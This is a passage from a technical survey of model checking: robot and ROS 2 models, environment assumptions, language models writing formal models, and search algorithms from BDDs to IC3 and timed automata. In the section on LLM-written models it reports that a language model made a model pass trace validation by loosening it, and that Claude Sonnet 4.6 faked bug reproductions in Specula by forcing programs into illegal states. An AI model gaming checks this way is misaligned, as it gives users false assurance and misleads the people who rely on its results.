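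Designers can also write a checkable design from the start. RoboChart is a design language for robot software in which every diagram has an exact mathematical meaning. Its tool, RoboTool, generates a model for PRISM, a model checker for systems with probabilities, and translates requirements written in restricted English into formulas. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) reports that the generated model was larger than expected, because it contains every interaction between the robot's controllers and state machines. Designers therefore avoid translating the design themselves, but PRISM has a larger model to search. The check covers only the design, so a programmer who departs from it can introduce errors that the check would miss.

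Many robots run on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which connects separate programs, called nodes, through messages. One way to model these systems is with ready-made templates for UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with real-time clocks. The templates have to match the ROS 2 release, according to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026). An early release checked for expired timers continuously, while later ones check only at certain points, which changes how long a message may wait.

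*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) presents a translator for complete ROS 2 systems. Many robots use a *behaviour tree* to select the next skill, such as moving an object or recovering from a failure. AS2FM reads the tree directly from its definition file, but the user has to describe the nodes, the custom steps in the tree and the surroundings as state machines. AS2FM combines them into a network of Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to next states with known probabilities.

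Henkel and colleagues give the example of an assembly robot whose gripper drops the block half of the time. If a move fails, the robot must start its recovery within a time limit. A checker that samples random runs estimated the probability of meeting this requirement at 0.499, so the robot missed the limit practically every time the block fell. Its behavior tree checked for a fallen block only before the move began. Henkel and colleagues replaced one element of the tree with a version that keeps checking during the move, and the estimated probability rose to 1. The analysis took less than a second. Because sampling can miss rare cases, the result does not prove that the robot always starts its recovery in time.

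The hand-written state machines can introduce errors into AS2FM's models because the translation doesn't check them against the nodes' code. The translation also gives each type of event a single slot, so a sender has to wait until the receiver has processed the previous one. A real ROS 2 queue can hold several messages, so a fault that requires two queued messages would not appear in the model.

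### The surroundings

An *environment model* describes what the surroundings may do. There is usually no code or design to derive it from, so the engineer starts by allowing everything nobody can rule out. The 1997 team's model allowed a property on the spacecraft to fail at any moment. If the model had allowed failures only while the daemon was asleep, SPIN would not have found the race condition.

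A model that allows everything the surroundings might do can make a requirement impossible to meet. Suppose a cart with a top speed of 1 starts braking at distance 2 from a wall, but the floor may be wet. In a skid, the cart brakes but its speed stays the same. A model without skids leaves out a real danger. Allowing a skid at every step rules out every useful design, because any cart that ever moves can slide into the wall. If the engineer allows at most two skids per run, the check succeeds, because the cart may slide from distance 2 to 1 and from 1 to 0, but then it stops.

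The proof that the cart does not crash now holds only if the cart skids at most twice. Somebody has to justify that limit, perhaps with measurements of the floor. The model also needs a variable to count the skids, which can as much as triple the number of states. The safe-distance formula of RSS rests on a similar assumption, that the car in front never brakes harder than *b*max.

A hostile environment at least produces counterexamples that an expert can recognise as absurd. In *UPPAAi*, Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe checking whether messages in a network with fixed time slots still meet their deadlines when the devices' clocks disagree. One of the schedules tolerated offsets of up to two ticks when each device had its own clock offset. When the model instead let timing vary independently at every event, the checker reported missed deadlines even with perfect clocks.

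Another of their cases concerned a storm-water pond. In the heaviest rain, 180 cubic metres of water flowed in per minute, while the fully open outlet could drain only 60, so no controller could prevent the pond from overflowing. Anthropic's language model Claude, which was building the model for the user, doubled the outlet, and overflows became about five times less severe. This change is reasonable advice for somebody planning a pond, but if the pond already exists, the check would describe a better pond than the real one. Claude also pointed out that the rain was far heavier than normal, at 34 to 108 millimetres a day compared with about 2 in Denmark.

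Liveness requirements, such as "every request is answered", need a further assumption. If the surroundings may stay idle forever, such a requirement fails whenever the answer depends on them. The engineer can add a fairness condition that rules out endless idling, but must be sure that the real surroundings meet it. Too many assumptions are also dangerous, because if they exclude every run in which a pedestrian appears, the car vacuously passes every requirement about pedestrians.

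### Models written by language models

Researchers have also tried to reduce the work of modelling by using language models to write the formal models. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, reviewed 34 studies published between 2022 and April 2026 and found that language models generally write grammatical models but have trouble getting the meaning right. Common remedies are to feed the checker's counterexamples back to the language model and to have a person review the result.

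*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) automatically tests whether language models can write accurate formal models of real systems. A language model is given a system's code and writes a model of it in TLA+. Programs then check whether the TLA+ model is grammatical, whether it runs, whether it can reproduce recorded runs of the real code, and whether it satisfies known requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% on all four tests for a simple lock of 213 lines. When four language models were prompted directly to model Etcd Raft, 2,159 lines of code that keep several computers in agreement, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the third test, where it scored 8%.

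Even short programs can be hard to model. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested several older language models on 400 short Python programs. Nested loops and complicated data structures made a program hard to model, but the difficulty of its algorithm did not reliably predict how hard it would be.

*Trace validation* checks that a model can reproduce recorded runs of the real code, but it does not show whether the model also allows behaviour the code lacks. Language models exploit this. While modelling Kudu, a storage system that also uses the Raft protocol, a language model made a recorded run fit by letting a computer overwrite the end of its log at any time. The revised model passed trace validation, but it allowed a late message to delete an entry that the system had already confirmed.

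*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) caught this error by also running a model checker on the repaired model. The system uses language models to read a program, infer its requirements and write the TLA+ model. It repeats both checks until the model allows the recorded runs and breaks none of the inferred requirements, or until it finds a possible bug. It then tries to reproduce each remaining violation in the real code. If the code cannot behave that way, Specula goes back to repair the model or the requirement.

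Specula found 249 bugs in 48 programs, 200 of them by model checking. One was a deadlock that had been in a library of the GCC compiler for about five years. Checking a program took a median of 3.7 hours and $57, whereas the researchers had previously spent months building models by hand. Specula had to repair its first model for all 48 programs. Slightly under half of the violations it tried to reproduce were real bugs, and about as many came from mistakes in the model or the requirements.

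The repeated checks seem to matter more than the language model's knowledge of TLA+. On five of the programs, Specula found 62 bugs with Claude Opus 4.8, while the same language model found 3 with standard TLA+ tools and 2 without them. One of the models it wrote unaided caused a false alarm by letting a message reach a client that had already unsubscribed, which the code rules out. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found only 10 of the 62 bugs. In six cases, Sonnet faked a reproduction by putting the running program into an illegal state.

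These results show that Specula is good at finding bugs, but they do not prove the programs correct. To keep the search small, Specula often switches off events such as crashes or limits how often they occur. Any violation it finds in this reduced model also exists in the full model, but it misses violations that depend on the excluded events. The recorded runs also omit any behavior that did not occur during recording.

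*PAT-Agent* (2025) presents a system that writes models from plain-language descriptions and uses counterexamples to repair them until they satisfy the requirements. This makes sense for a design that nobody has built yet. If the machine already exists, a counterexample may show a real fault, and repairing the model would hide it.

UPPAAi, which connects Claude to UPPAAL, leaves the user in charge of the requirements. A property counts as trustworthy only after it has failed on a deliberately broken version of the model. In one case, a conveyor belt used a single timer to eject black boxes. A second box restarted the timer before the first had reached the ejector, so the first box stayed on the belt. Claude gave each black box its own timer, and the properties held. Claude then restored the single timer, and the properties failed again, which showed that they could detect the fault.

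Claude also found and fixed two bugs in a model of cars changing lanes, which Dolog and colleagues had repeatedly failed to repair. It shortened the lanes from 700 units to 120 to keep the search manageable. Dolog and colleagues ran a single session for each case and judged the results themselves. They leave it to experts in the field to decide whether a model fits the real system.

There is less evidence for robots. Newcomb and Ochoa found only one study in which language models wrote Markov decision processes for model checking. In that study, Saccon and colleagues started from plain-language descriptions of a task and used the checker Storm to compute a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that a robot could follow. Specula's main safeguard, replaying a suspicious run in the program's code, is hard to transfer to such models because they can include things that have no code, such as pedestrians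 and wet floors.

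## Running the check, from chips to software

Suppose a controller always drives the cart at the highest speed that won't crash it in the next step. The controller hits the wall only when it has no other choice. Whether that can happen depends on states several steps away, which a model checker has to find. Researchers have developed several algorithms for this search since 1981, mostly to handle models too large for the earlier ones.

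### Searching state by state

The oldest algorithm, explicit search, stores every state it has visited and a queue of states it has yet to explore.

1. Put the initial states in the queue.
2. Take the first state from the queue and compute every state that can follow it.
3. If one of these violates the property, report the run that leads there. Otherwise, add the new ones to the queue and store which state each came from.
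4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty. The search has then covered every reachable state, so the property holds.

At (5, 0), the cart can stand still or speed up to 1, and the controller chooses 1. The search moves on to (4, 1) and then to (2, 2). There, the cart would hit the wall at speed 3, so the controller holds speed 2 and the cart arrives at (0, 2). The cart is now at the wall and can slow down only to 1, so it crashes. The checker follows the stored links back to the start and prints the run.

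| State | Speeds the cart can take next | Of these, speeds that avoid an immediate crash | Of these, speeds that still let it stop in time | Controller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (4, 1) | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 1, 2, 3 | none | none | crash |

A checker normally prints only the states, and the engineer works out the rest. Reading the run backwards helps. At (0, 2) the crash is already unavoidable, so the mistake must have come earlier. At (2, 2) the cart could still have slowed to 1, moved to (1, 1) and stopped there. The controller went wrong at (2, 2) because its rule checks one step ahead, while a cart at speed 2 needs two steps to stop.

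A better rule is to choose the highest speed from which the cart can still stop before the wall. The cart then goes through (5, 0), (4, 1), (2, 2), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), where it stays. The queue is empty after six states, which proves that this controller never crashes the cart.

Because the queue holds states in the order the search found them, the first violation is also one of the shortest, which makes it easier to read. The drawback of explicit search is that it uses memory for every visited state. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, in their *Turing Lecture*, consider it adequate for systems with about a million states. Computers with more memory have raised that figure, but state explosion can exhaust any amount of memory.

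### Endless runs and irrelevant orders

The queue finds violations of safety properties. A liveness property such as G (*request* → F *answer*) needs a different search, based on Büchi automata. In 1986, Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper showed how to reduce any LTL formula to a search for a cycle:

1. Negate the formula. Here this gives F (*request* ∧ G ¬*answer*), which means that some request never gets an answer.
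2. Build a Büchi automaton for the negated formula. Two states are enough. In the first, the automaton may read anything. When a request arrives without an answer, it may move to the second, where it can stay only while no answer comes. The second state is the accepting one.
3. Combine the model and the automaton into a *product*, whose states are pairs of a model state and an automaton state.
4. Look for a pair that contains the accepting state, that the product can reach, and that lies on a cycle.

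Such a cycle is a run in which a request arrives and the system loops forever without answering it. The checker prints the path to the cycle and the cycle itself. If there is no such cycle, the original formula holds. The running time grows linearly with the size of the model but exponentially with the length of the formula. The exponential growth is usually tolerable because formulas are short.

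Gerard Holzmann's SPIN, the checker that found the errors in the Remote Agent, builds the product during the search, so it can report a violation long before the product is complete. Starting in 1989, a team of five at AT&T used an earlier checker of Holzmann's on the design of software for digital telephone networks. Clarke and Wing report in *Formal Methods* that the team found more than a hundred errors and discovered that many of the original requirements contradicted one another.

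SPIN also uses *partial-order reduction* to cut the number of states that arise when processes act in different orders. Suppose ten carts on separate tracks each take one step. They can do so in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different combinations of positions. Every order ends in the same state, so if the requirement doesn't depend on the order of the moves, the checker can follow just one order, which passes through only 11 states. The checker must first establish that the steps are independent, meaning that neither prevents the other and that both orders have the same result. It must also avoid postponing one process for ever while it follows a cycle of the others.

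Partial-order reduction works well for communicating programs, which mostly run independently. It doesn't help with a circuit whose parts all change on the same clock tick, because there is only one order to consider.

### Sets of states in place of single states

In the autumn of 1987, Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that a checker could handle sets of states at once by describing them with formulas. The cart's distance can be stored in three bits and its speed in two, *v*₁ and *v*₀. The formula *v*₁ describes all 12 states in which the speed is 2 or 3. In a large system, a one-line formula may describe billions of states.

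McMillan stored these formulas as *binary decision diagrams* (BDDs), which Randal Bryant had developed in 1986. A BDD is a graph that tests one bit after another in a fixed order and ends in "true" or "false". It leaves out tests that make no difference and merges identical parts. For a given bit order, every set has exactly one BDD, so the checker can immediately determine whether two sets are equal.

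To find out which states lead to a crash, the checker starts with *Z*₀, the states from which the next step crashes, and repeatedly adds the states that can enter the set in one step:

*Z*ᵢ₊₁(*s*) = *Z*ᵢ(*s*) ∨ ∃*s*′ (*R*(*s*, *s*′) ∧ *Z*ᵢ(*s*′))

Here *R*(*s*, *s*′) is true if the system can go from *s* to *s*′. The computation ends when the set stops growing. For the first, faulty controller, the sets contain 3, 10, 15 and 16 states, and the last one includes (5, 0), so the cart crashes. The eight states outside this last set include (4, 0). A tester who started the cart four cells from the wall would therefore have seen it stop safely.

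Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990) presented this method in *Symbolic model checking*, whose subtitle, "10²⁰ states and beyond", became famous. In the journal version, Burch and colleagues (1992) tested it on pipelines, circuits that work on several instructions at once, as on an assembly line. A version with 12-bit registers had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. For an 8-bit version, the diagram of all possible steps had 42,000 nodes and the check took about 22 minutes. The number of nodes grew only in proportion to the number of bits, because each bit position did the same work and passed little information to the next. Later refinements raised the number of states that could be checked to more than 10¹²⁰.

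These figures reflect how regular a system is more than how large it is, and the method can fail on a much smaller system with an irregular structure. Whether a check is possible can also depend on the order of the bits. For the formula (*a*₁ ∧ *b*₁) ∨ … ∨ (*a*₁₀ ∧ *b*₁₀), a BDD that tests each *a* next to its *b* has 20 nodes, but one that tests all the *a*s first has 2,046. The BDD for the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two numbers is exponentially large in every order.

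McMillan's checker SMV made the method available to others. *NUSMV*, by Cimatti, Clarke and colleagues, describes a re-engineered successor to SMV. A later version, nuXmv, adds newer algorithms.

### Futurebus+ and the Pentium

*Cache coherence* protocols were perhaps the earliest commercial application of model checking, according to McMillan's *Parameterized Verification of the FLASH Cache Coherence Protocol by Compositional Model Checking*. Processors that share a memory keep local copies of parts of it, and the protocol must ensure that no processor uses an outdated copy. Errors depend on rare sequences of messages, which makes them hard to find by testing.

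Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (1993), in *Verification of the Futurebus+ Cache Coherence Protocol*, used SMV to check the cache coherence protocol in a published IEEE standard for connecting processors and memory. Development had begun in 1988, and the designers had relied on informal methods to validate the protocol. SMV found several errors that nobody had noticed. Clarke and Wing think this was the first time an automatic tool had found errors in an IEEE standard. By June 1996, the first commercial verification tools were coming onto the market (IEEE Spectrum, 1996).

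In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong results for certain divisions. Intel first treated this as a minor technical problem, but after weeks of bad publicity it agreed to replace the chips, which cost $475 million. The divider used a lookup table with missing entries. Intel blamed a faulty script for omitting five entries, but *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the actual circuit, found 16 missing and traced them to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table. Only five of the 16 can cause a wrong result.

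The BDD methods of the time could not check a whole divider circuit at once, so Intel's engineers split such circuits into parts and used theorem proving to combine the results. Their first large effort, on the floating-point circuits of the Pentium Pro, was a one-off research project. With the Pentium 4, verification became part of the design work. In *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (2001), Bentley reports more than 10,000 proofs, mostly by model checking, in the areas where errors had gone undetected in earlier chips.

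The proofs found over 100 errors, a small share of the 7,855 that Intel recorded before it sent the design to the factory. Simulation and people reading the code found most of the others, but Bentley estimates that about 20 of the errors found by proof would have escaped every other check before manufacture. One of them affected multiplication and would have appeared about once in 5 × 10²⁰ random pairs of numbers. Intel's simulations had covered some 200 billion clock cycles, which the finished chip would run through in a few minutes. Bentley believes that this error, or a similar one affecting addition, could have led to another recall.

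Intel went further with the Core i7, replacing coverage-driven testing, its main form of simulation, with formal verification for the part of the chip that carries out more than 2,700 kinds of internal instruction. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe the change in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009). The work took about 20 person-years, and the team was perhaps slightly larger than a testing team would have been.

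Three errors in this part still reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other part. In one case, the specification left open what should happen. In another, the team had not yet verified the circuit. In the third, the circuit followed its protocol, but the protocol was wrong. None of the errors came from a fault in the checking program. The work was far from automatic, because engineers wrote many of the invariants themselves.

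### Searching to a fixed depth

BDDs describe all the states that a system can reach, which is more than an engineer needs to find one error. *Bounded model checking*, which Armin Biere, Clarke and colleagues introduced in 1999, looks only for violations within *k* steps. It relies on a *SAT solver*, a program that finds values making a logical formula true or shows that there are none. For a safety property, the checker gives the solver the formula

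*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *R*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *R*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (*B*(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ *B*(*s*ₖ))

where *I* describes the initial states, *R* the allowed steps and *B* the bad states. The formula contains a separate copy of the system's variables for every step, so the checker has "unrolled" the model. If the solver finds suitable values, they are the counterexample. If it finds none, the checker increases *k* and tries again.

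If the crash is modeled as an extra state, the formula for the faulty cart controller has no solution for *k* = 1, 2 or 3. At *k* = 4, the solver returns the sequence (5, 0), (4, 1), (2, 2), (0, 2) and the crash. A version for liveness properties requires that the last state lead back to an earlier one and that the good event never occur in the sequence.

SAT solvers avoid the problem of ordering the bits, and they improved greatly in the 1990s and 2000s. In the *Turing Lecture*, Clarke describes a circuit with 9,510 memory bits and 9,499 inputs. Its formula had 4 million variables, and the solver found the shortest error, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. In 2009, Clarke called bounded checking probably the most widely used form of model checking.

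A bounded check that finds no violation proves only that none occurs within *k* steps. In principle, the engineer can extend the proof to runs of any length by choosing a *k* so large that any longer run must repeat a state. Five steps are enough for the corrected cart, because by then it has reached (0, 0) and stays there. For a real circuit, working out a sufficient *k* is very hard, and the resulting formula may be far too large to solve.

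### Software and the refinement loop

Hardware companies adopted model checking well before software companies did. A chip has a fixed number of memory bits, so it is a finite-state system, and Sifakis notes in the *Turing Lecture* that tools can translate its design into logical equations fairly directly. A C program has numbers, memory and a stack of unfinished procedure calls that can grow without a practical limit, and its pointers let two names refer to the same piece of memory. To check such a program, people first have to define exactly what its instructions mean and then leave out most of its data. Hardware companies also had more to gain from checking, because they can't rewire a chip after selling it, whereas a software company can send out a correction.

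Choosing which details to leave out of a model is the hard part. When the cart model without speed produced a false alarm, the engineer had to study the alarm to see which detail was missing. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR) automates this work. Clarke and colleagues developed it for hardware in 2000, building on earlier work by Robert Kurshan. A group at Microsoft independently did the same for C programs in its SLAM project, which also began in 2000, according to *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004).

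SLAM checks device drivers, the programs through which Windows controls printers, disks and other equipment. A driver has to follow rules about how it calls the operating system. For example, it must take and release a lock in strict alternation. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* illustrates the method with a piece of code that takes a lock if *x* > 0, does some work, and releases the lock if *x* > 0:

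1. SLAM replaces the program with an abstraction that contains a single true-or-false variable, "the lock is taken". Since the abstraction leaves out *x*, both conditions may turn out either way.
2. A BDD-based checker searches the abstraction and finds a violation in which the program skips taking the lock but then releases it.
3. SLAM follows this path through the original code and collects the conditions it requires. They say that *x* > 0 is false the first time and true the second. Since *x* does not change in between, no input can produce this path, so it is a false alarm.
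4. SLAM takes the statement "*x* > 0" from the contradiction and adds it to the abstraction as a second variable.
5. The checker searches again and finds no violation. The abstraction is sound, so the code obeys the rule.

If the path in step 3 had been possible, SLAM would have reported it as a real error. The loop can also run forever, because each round rules out one false alarm and the next may bring another. For example, if a program counts up from 0 and the requirement is that the counter never equals −1, a tool may keep adding "*x* = 0", "*x* = 1", "*x* = 2" and so on, even though "*x* ≥ 0" alone would be enough to prove the requirement.

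SLAM became the core of Static Driver Verifier, a tool that Microsoft distributes to driver developers. An early version found about one real error per driver in 30 sample drivers that Microsoft had already tested well. These samples mattered because other companies copied code from them. During the development of Windows 7, released in 2009, the tool ran after all the other tools and still found 270 real errors in 140 drivers. Of the errors it reported, 90% were real for the older of two driver families and 98% for the newer one.

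In one large trial, the tool checked 100 drivers against 80 rules. The 8,000 runs took about 30 hours on an eight-core computer. Microsoft stopped any run that reached 20 minutes, and over 97% ended with a proof or an error. The largest driver had about 30,000 lines. SLAM could not handle programs of hundreds of thousands of lines, several processes running at once, or properties that depend on complicated data structures in memory.

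Drivers suited the method unusually well. Their rules mostly concern the order of calls, so a few true-or-false statements are often enough, and thousands of drivers share the same rules. Writing the rules was still hard, and a senior manager complained, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." Microsoft later developed guidelines that let ordinary engineers and interns write them. For the newer family of drivers, engineers wrote the rules while others were still designing the interface, and they changed the interface when a rule was awkward to express. This probably explains part of the tool's better record with those drivers.

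Cloud companies have mostly checked designs, which avoids the difficulties of C. Engineers at Amazon Web Services began writing designs in TLA+ in 2011 and checking them with TLC, an explicit-state checker that can keep its visited states on disk. In 2015 they reported that TLC had found an error that could make the database DynamoDB lose data. The shortest run that led to the error was 35 steps long, and design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed it. As with RoboChart, this kind of check doesn't show whether the programmers followed the design.

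### Proof by induction and IC3

Bounded checking finds errors quickly but rarely proves that there are none. Induction can prove their absence without a long unrolling. A property is *inductive* if it holds in every initial state and no step leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails. A solver can check this with a formula for a single step, however long the runs are.

Most requirements are true without being inductive. With the corrected controller, the cart never crashes, but "the cart has not crashed" is not inductive. In state (0, 2), the cart has not crashed, but it will crash at the next step even if the controller brakes as hard as it can. The induction step considers all states, reachable or not, so (0, 2) is a *counterexample to induction* even though the cart never reaches it.

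The remedy is a stronger statement that is inductive and implies the requirement. For the cart, this is

*d* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2

The right side is the distance the cart needs to brake to a stop, since from speed *v* it still moves *v* − 1 cells, then *v* − 2, and so on. The statement holds at (5, 0), and the corrected controller always keeps it true. It excludes four states: (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3) and (2, 3). A person can work out this statement from the physics of the cart, but for a circuit with thousands of memory bits, nobody may know the correct statement.

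The algorithm IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, builds such statements automatically. On the corrected cart, it could proceed like this:

1. A SAT solver looks for a state that has not crashed but can crash in the next step. It returns (0, 2).
2. The solver looks for a state that leads to (0, 2) and finds (2, 3), from which even full braking takes the cart there.
3. No state leads to (2, 3), and the cart does not start there, so IC3 excludes it. Nothing that remains leads to (0, 2), so IC3 excludes that state too.
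4. IC3 excludes (0, 3) and (1, 3) in the same way. None of the 20 remaining states can crash or enter an excluded state, which completes the proof.

If the chain of predecessors had led back to (5, 0), it would have been a real counterexample. Excluding one state at a time would take too long on a large system, so IC3 tries to widen each exclusion, for example from (2, 3) to all states with speed 3 and a distance below 3. Some exclusions are valid only for the first few steps, so IC3 builds a series of sets, each containing all states that the system can reach within a certain number of steps and possibly some others. When two neighbouring sets become equal, that set is an inductive invariant.

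IC3, also known as *property directed reachability*, is now a standard way to prove safety properties of circuits. *CIll* (2026) says it handles larger hardware designs than other methods that can give complete proofs. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (2025) presents a recent tool based on it. But the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition still had 46 problems that no competing program solved.

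### Invariants from neural networks and language models

IC3 usually builds its invariants from the circuit's memory bits. If the shortest proof depends on a relation that the circuit does not store, such as the cart's braking distance, IC3 may have to assemble it from a huge number of small exclusions. A language model given the design may identify the relation and write it directly.

In CIll, a language model proposes an invariant and a model checker tests it. If the invariant is false, the checker returns an ordinary counterexample. If it is true but not inductive, the checker returns a counterexample to induction. The language model then revises its proposal, and the process continues until the accumulated invariants make the original property inductive.

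Using language models to propose invariants is relatively safe because the checker verifies every proposal. A wrong invariant wastes time but cannot produce a wrong proof. This holds only if the checker proves each added statement, because an unproved assumption could make the check succeed vacuously.

Researchers have made more measurable progress with loop invariants, which people had to find by hand in the proofs of the 1970s. Code2Inv is a standard collection of 133 short programs with loops. An earlier system, LEMUR, combined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a verifier and solved 107 of them. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) reports that newer reasoning models solved all 133 when paired with a solver that checks their answers and returns the mistakes. The collection is therefore now too easy to show further progress, and results on its short loops are weak evidence of how well these methods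 would work on programs the size of a device driver.

*Quokka* (2025) instead measures whether an invariant makes verification faster. An invariant can be correct without being useful. For example, "the cart's speed never exceeds 3" is correct and even inductive, but it does not help prove that the cart never crashes. Counting correct invariants can therefore make a language model look more useful than it is.

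Four papers from 2026 use language models to help find proofs. *Agentic-IC3* uses them to guide IC3's proof search, and *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance* applies the idea to designs described in whole numbers instead of single bits. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* extends it to protocols that run on many computers. In *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*, AI agents write additional circuit properties that extend a proof from a fixed depth to any depth.

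Liveness properties need a different kind of evidence. One option is a *ranking function*, a whole number that falls with every step until the good event happens. Because it cannot fall below zero, the event must happen eventually. For the corrected controller, the distance *d* falls at every step until the cart reaches the wall, which proves F (*d* = 0). *Neural Model Checking* (2024) trains a neural network on test runs to act as a ranking function for a circuit and an LTL formula. A solver then checks the network against all possible steps, so the result is a proof even though the network learned from a limited number of runs. The researchers compared the method with two academic and two commercial checkers on 194 hardware problems and found it very effective. Finding a network that passes may take many attempts, but checking it is much easier than solving the original problem.

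### Choosing a method

An engineer with a new model should usually start with a bounded check, because first versions tend to contain errors and a bounded check finds the shallow ones within minutes. Once it stops finding errors, the choice of the next method depends on the system and the kind of answer the engineer needs.

| Task | Method | Example of a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Find errors quickly in a circuit or program | Bounded checking | nuXmv, CBMC (for C) |
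| Check processes that exchange messages | Explicit search, with partial-order reduction where possible | SPIN, TLC |
| Prove a safety property of a circuit | IC3 | rIC3, nuXmv |
| Check a CTL formula on a regular design | BDDs | NuSMV |
| Check the order of calls in C code | CEGAR | Static Driver Verifier |

Several methods can also run in parallel on the same problem, with the first to finish providing the answer. This is often the best approach because it is hard to predict which method will succeed just by looking at a model.

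A tool's progress messages usually help distinguish a run that will never finish from one that needs more time. In an explicit search, the queue should eventually begin to shrink. If it is still growing when memory is nearly full, the search will probably fail. With BDDs, the warning is a diagram that suddenly grows many times larger from one round to the next, or a tool that spends most of its time trying new orders of the bits. In a bounded check, each additional step may take twice as long as the one before, so the search can go only a few steps further. With CEGAR, a bad sign is that the tool keeps adding statements that differ only in a number. With IC3, it is a growing list of exclusions that each rule out very few states.

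More computing time seldom helps in these cases. The engineer can instead simplify the model further, for example by shortening the track from 500 cells to 5 or using two processes where the real system has ten. A proof for two processes does not automatically extend to ten, so the engineer has to argue separately that the larger system cannot fail in new ways. Sometimes an inductive invariant from the small model also holds in the larger one. The cart's braking rule, *d* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2, is the same on both tracks, and a solver can check it on the 500-cell track without visiting the states one by one.

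## Adding time, motion and chance to the model

So far, the cart has moved in whole cells, one step at a time, with a brake that always works. A real cart rolls smoothly, its computer takes a few milliseconds to react, and its brake sometimes slips. A model with only states and steps can express that the cart brakes before it reaches the wall, but not that it brakes 0.3 seconds before reaching it, or that the brake works nine times out of ten. Model checkers have extensions for time, continuous motion and probabilities. Continuous motion is the hardest of the three because no algorithm can check every model that includes it.

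### Clocks

The easiest way to add time is to count ticks. The engineer must then choose the tick length in advance, and the model loses the exact timing of events that fall between ticks. Shorter ticks are more accurate but need more states. A one-second timeout takes 10 states with 0.1-second ticks and 1,000 with one-millisecond ticks. Alur and Dill (1994) avoided this choice in *A theory of timed automata* by letting time take any real value.

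A *timed automaton* is a finite automaton with *clocks*, variables that all rise at the same rate and that a step can reset to 0. A step may have a *guard*, a condition on the clocks that must hold when the automaton takes it. A location (the finite part of the state) may have an *invariant*, a condition that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there, so an invariant can force the automaton to move on, while a guard only permits a step. *UPPAAL in a nutshell* (Larsen, Pettersson and Yi, 1997) gives an example in which one process can send a signal once its clock reaches 3 and must do so by 6. A second process can receive the signal once its own clock reaches 2 and must do so by 4. Both clocks start at 0, so the signal passes between times 3 and 4.

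Even this small system has infinitely many states, because a clock can show any real number. Alur and Dill proved that a checker can still search them all by grouping the clock values into finitely many *regions*. Two sets of clock values belong to the same region if they meet three conditions:

- Each clock has the same whole-number part in both, or is in both cases above the largest number that any guard compares it with.
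- The same clocks are exactly at a whole number.
- The fractional parts of the clocks are in the same order.

The first two conditions determine which guards hold now, since guards compare clocks with whole numbers. If a guard contains fractions, the engineer can choose a smaller unit of time. The third condition determines which clock will reach its next whole number first. For example, *x* = 0.3 and *y* = 0.7 are in the same region as *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 0.2, because in both cases *y* reaches 1 before *x*. Swapping the values of *x* and *y* gives a different region. From any two points in a region, the automaton can take the same steps, though perhaps after slightly different delays. The checker therefore needs to search only pairs of a location and a region. If no guard compares *x* with a number above 2 or *y* with a number above 1, there are 28 regions.

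With *n* clocks, the number of regions is at most

*n*! × 2ⁿ × (2*M*₁ + 2) × … × (2*M*ₙ + 2)

where *M*ᵢ is the largest number that a guard compares clock *i* with. For ten clocks and numbers up to 100, this comes to about 4 × 10³². The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that a moderate amount of memory is enough in principle but that every known algorithm can take exponential time. According to *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), models with one clock are much easier, but three clocks already make the problem as hard as it gets. Small additions can also make it unsolvable. If steps may subtract 1 from a clock, a timed automaton can imitate any computer program.

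UPPAAL, which researchers at Uppsala and Aalborg first released in 1995, works with larger groups called *zones*. A zone is a set of bounds on clocks and on the differences between them, such as 1 ≤ *x* ≤ 5 and *x* − *y* ≤ 3, and can cover many regions. *Model Checking Real-Time Systems* (Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that real-time model checking revealed the cause of a ten-year-old error in a protocol used by the electronics company Bang & Olufsen.

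The method is especially good at finding errors that occur only at an exact moment. In Fischer's protocol, each process writes its number into a shared variable within two time units, waits until more than two have passed, and enters only if its number is still there. Dolog and colleagues describe a session in which Claude changed "more than two" to "at least two". Two processes could then enter together if one checked the variable and the other wrote to it at exactly time 2. UPPAAL found this six-step run in 0.007 seconds. A random simulation would rarely hit that instant.

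The main limit is the number of clocks and processes. Partial-order reduction helps less than in untimed models, because the shared passage of time makes the processes depend on one another. Symmetry can help a lot. UPPAAL ran out of time on a conveyor belt with five black boxes when each box had its own name. After Claude made the boxes interchangeable, UPPAAL no longer had to search arrangements that differed only in which box was which, and the check took three seconds.

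### Continuous motion

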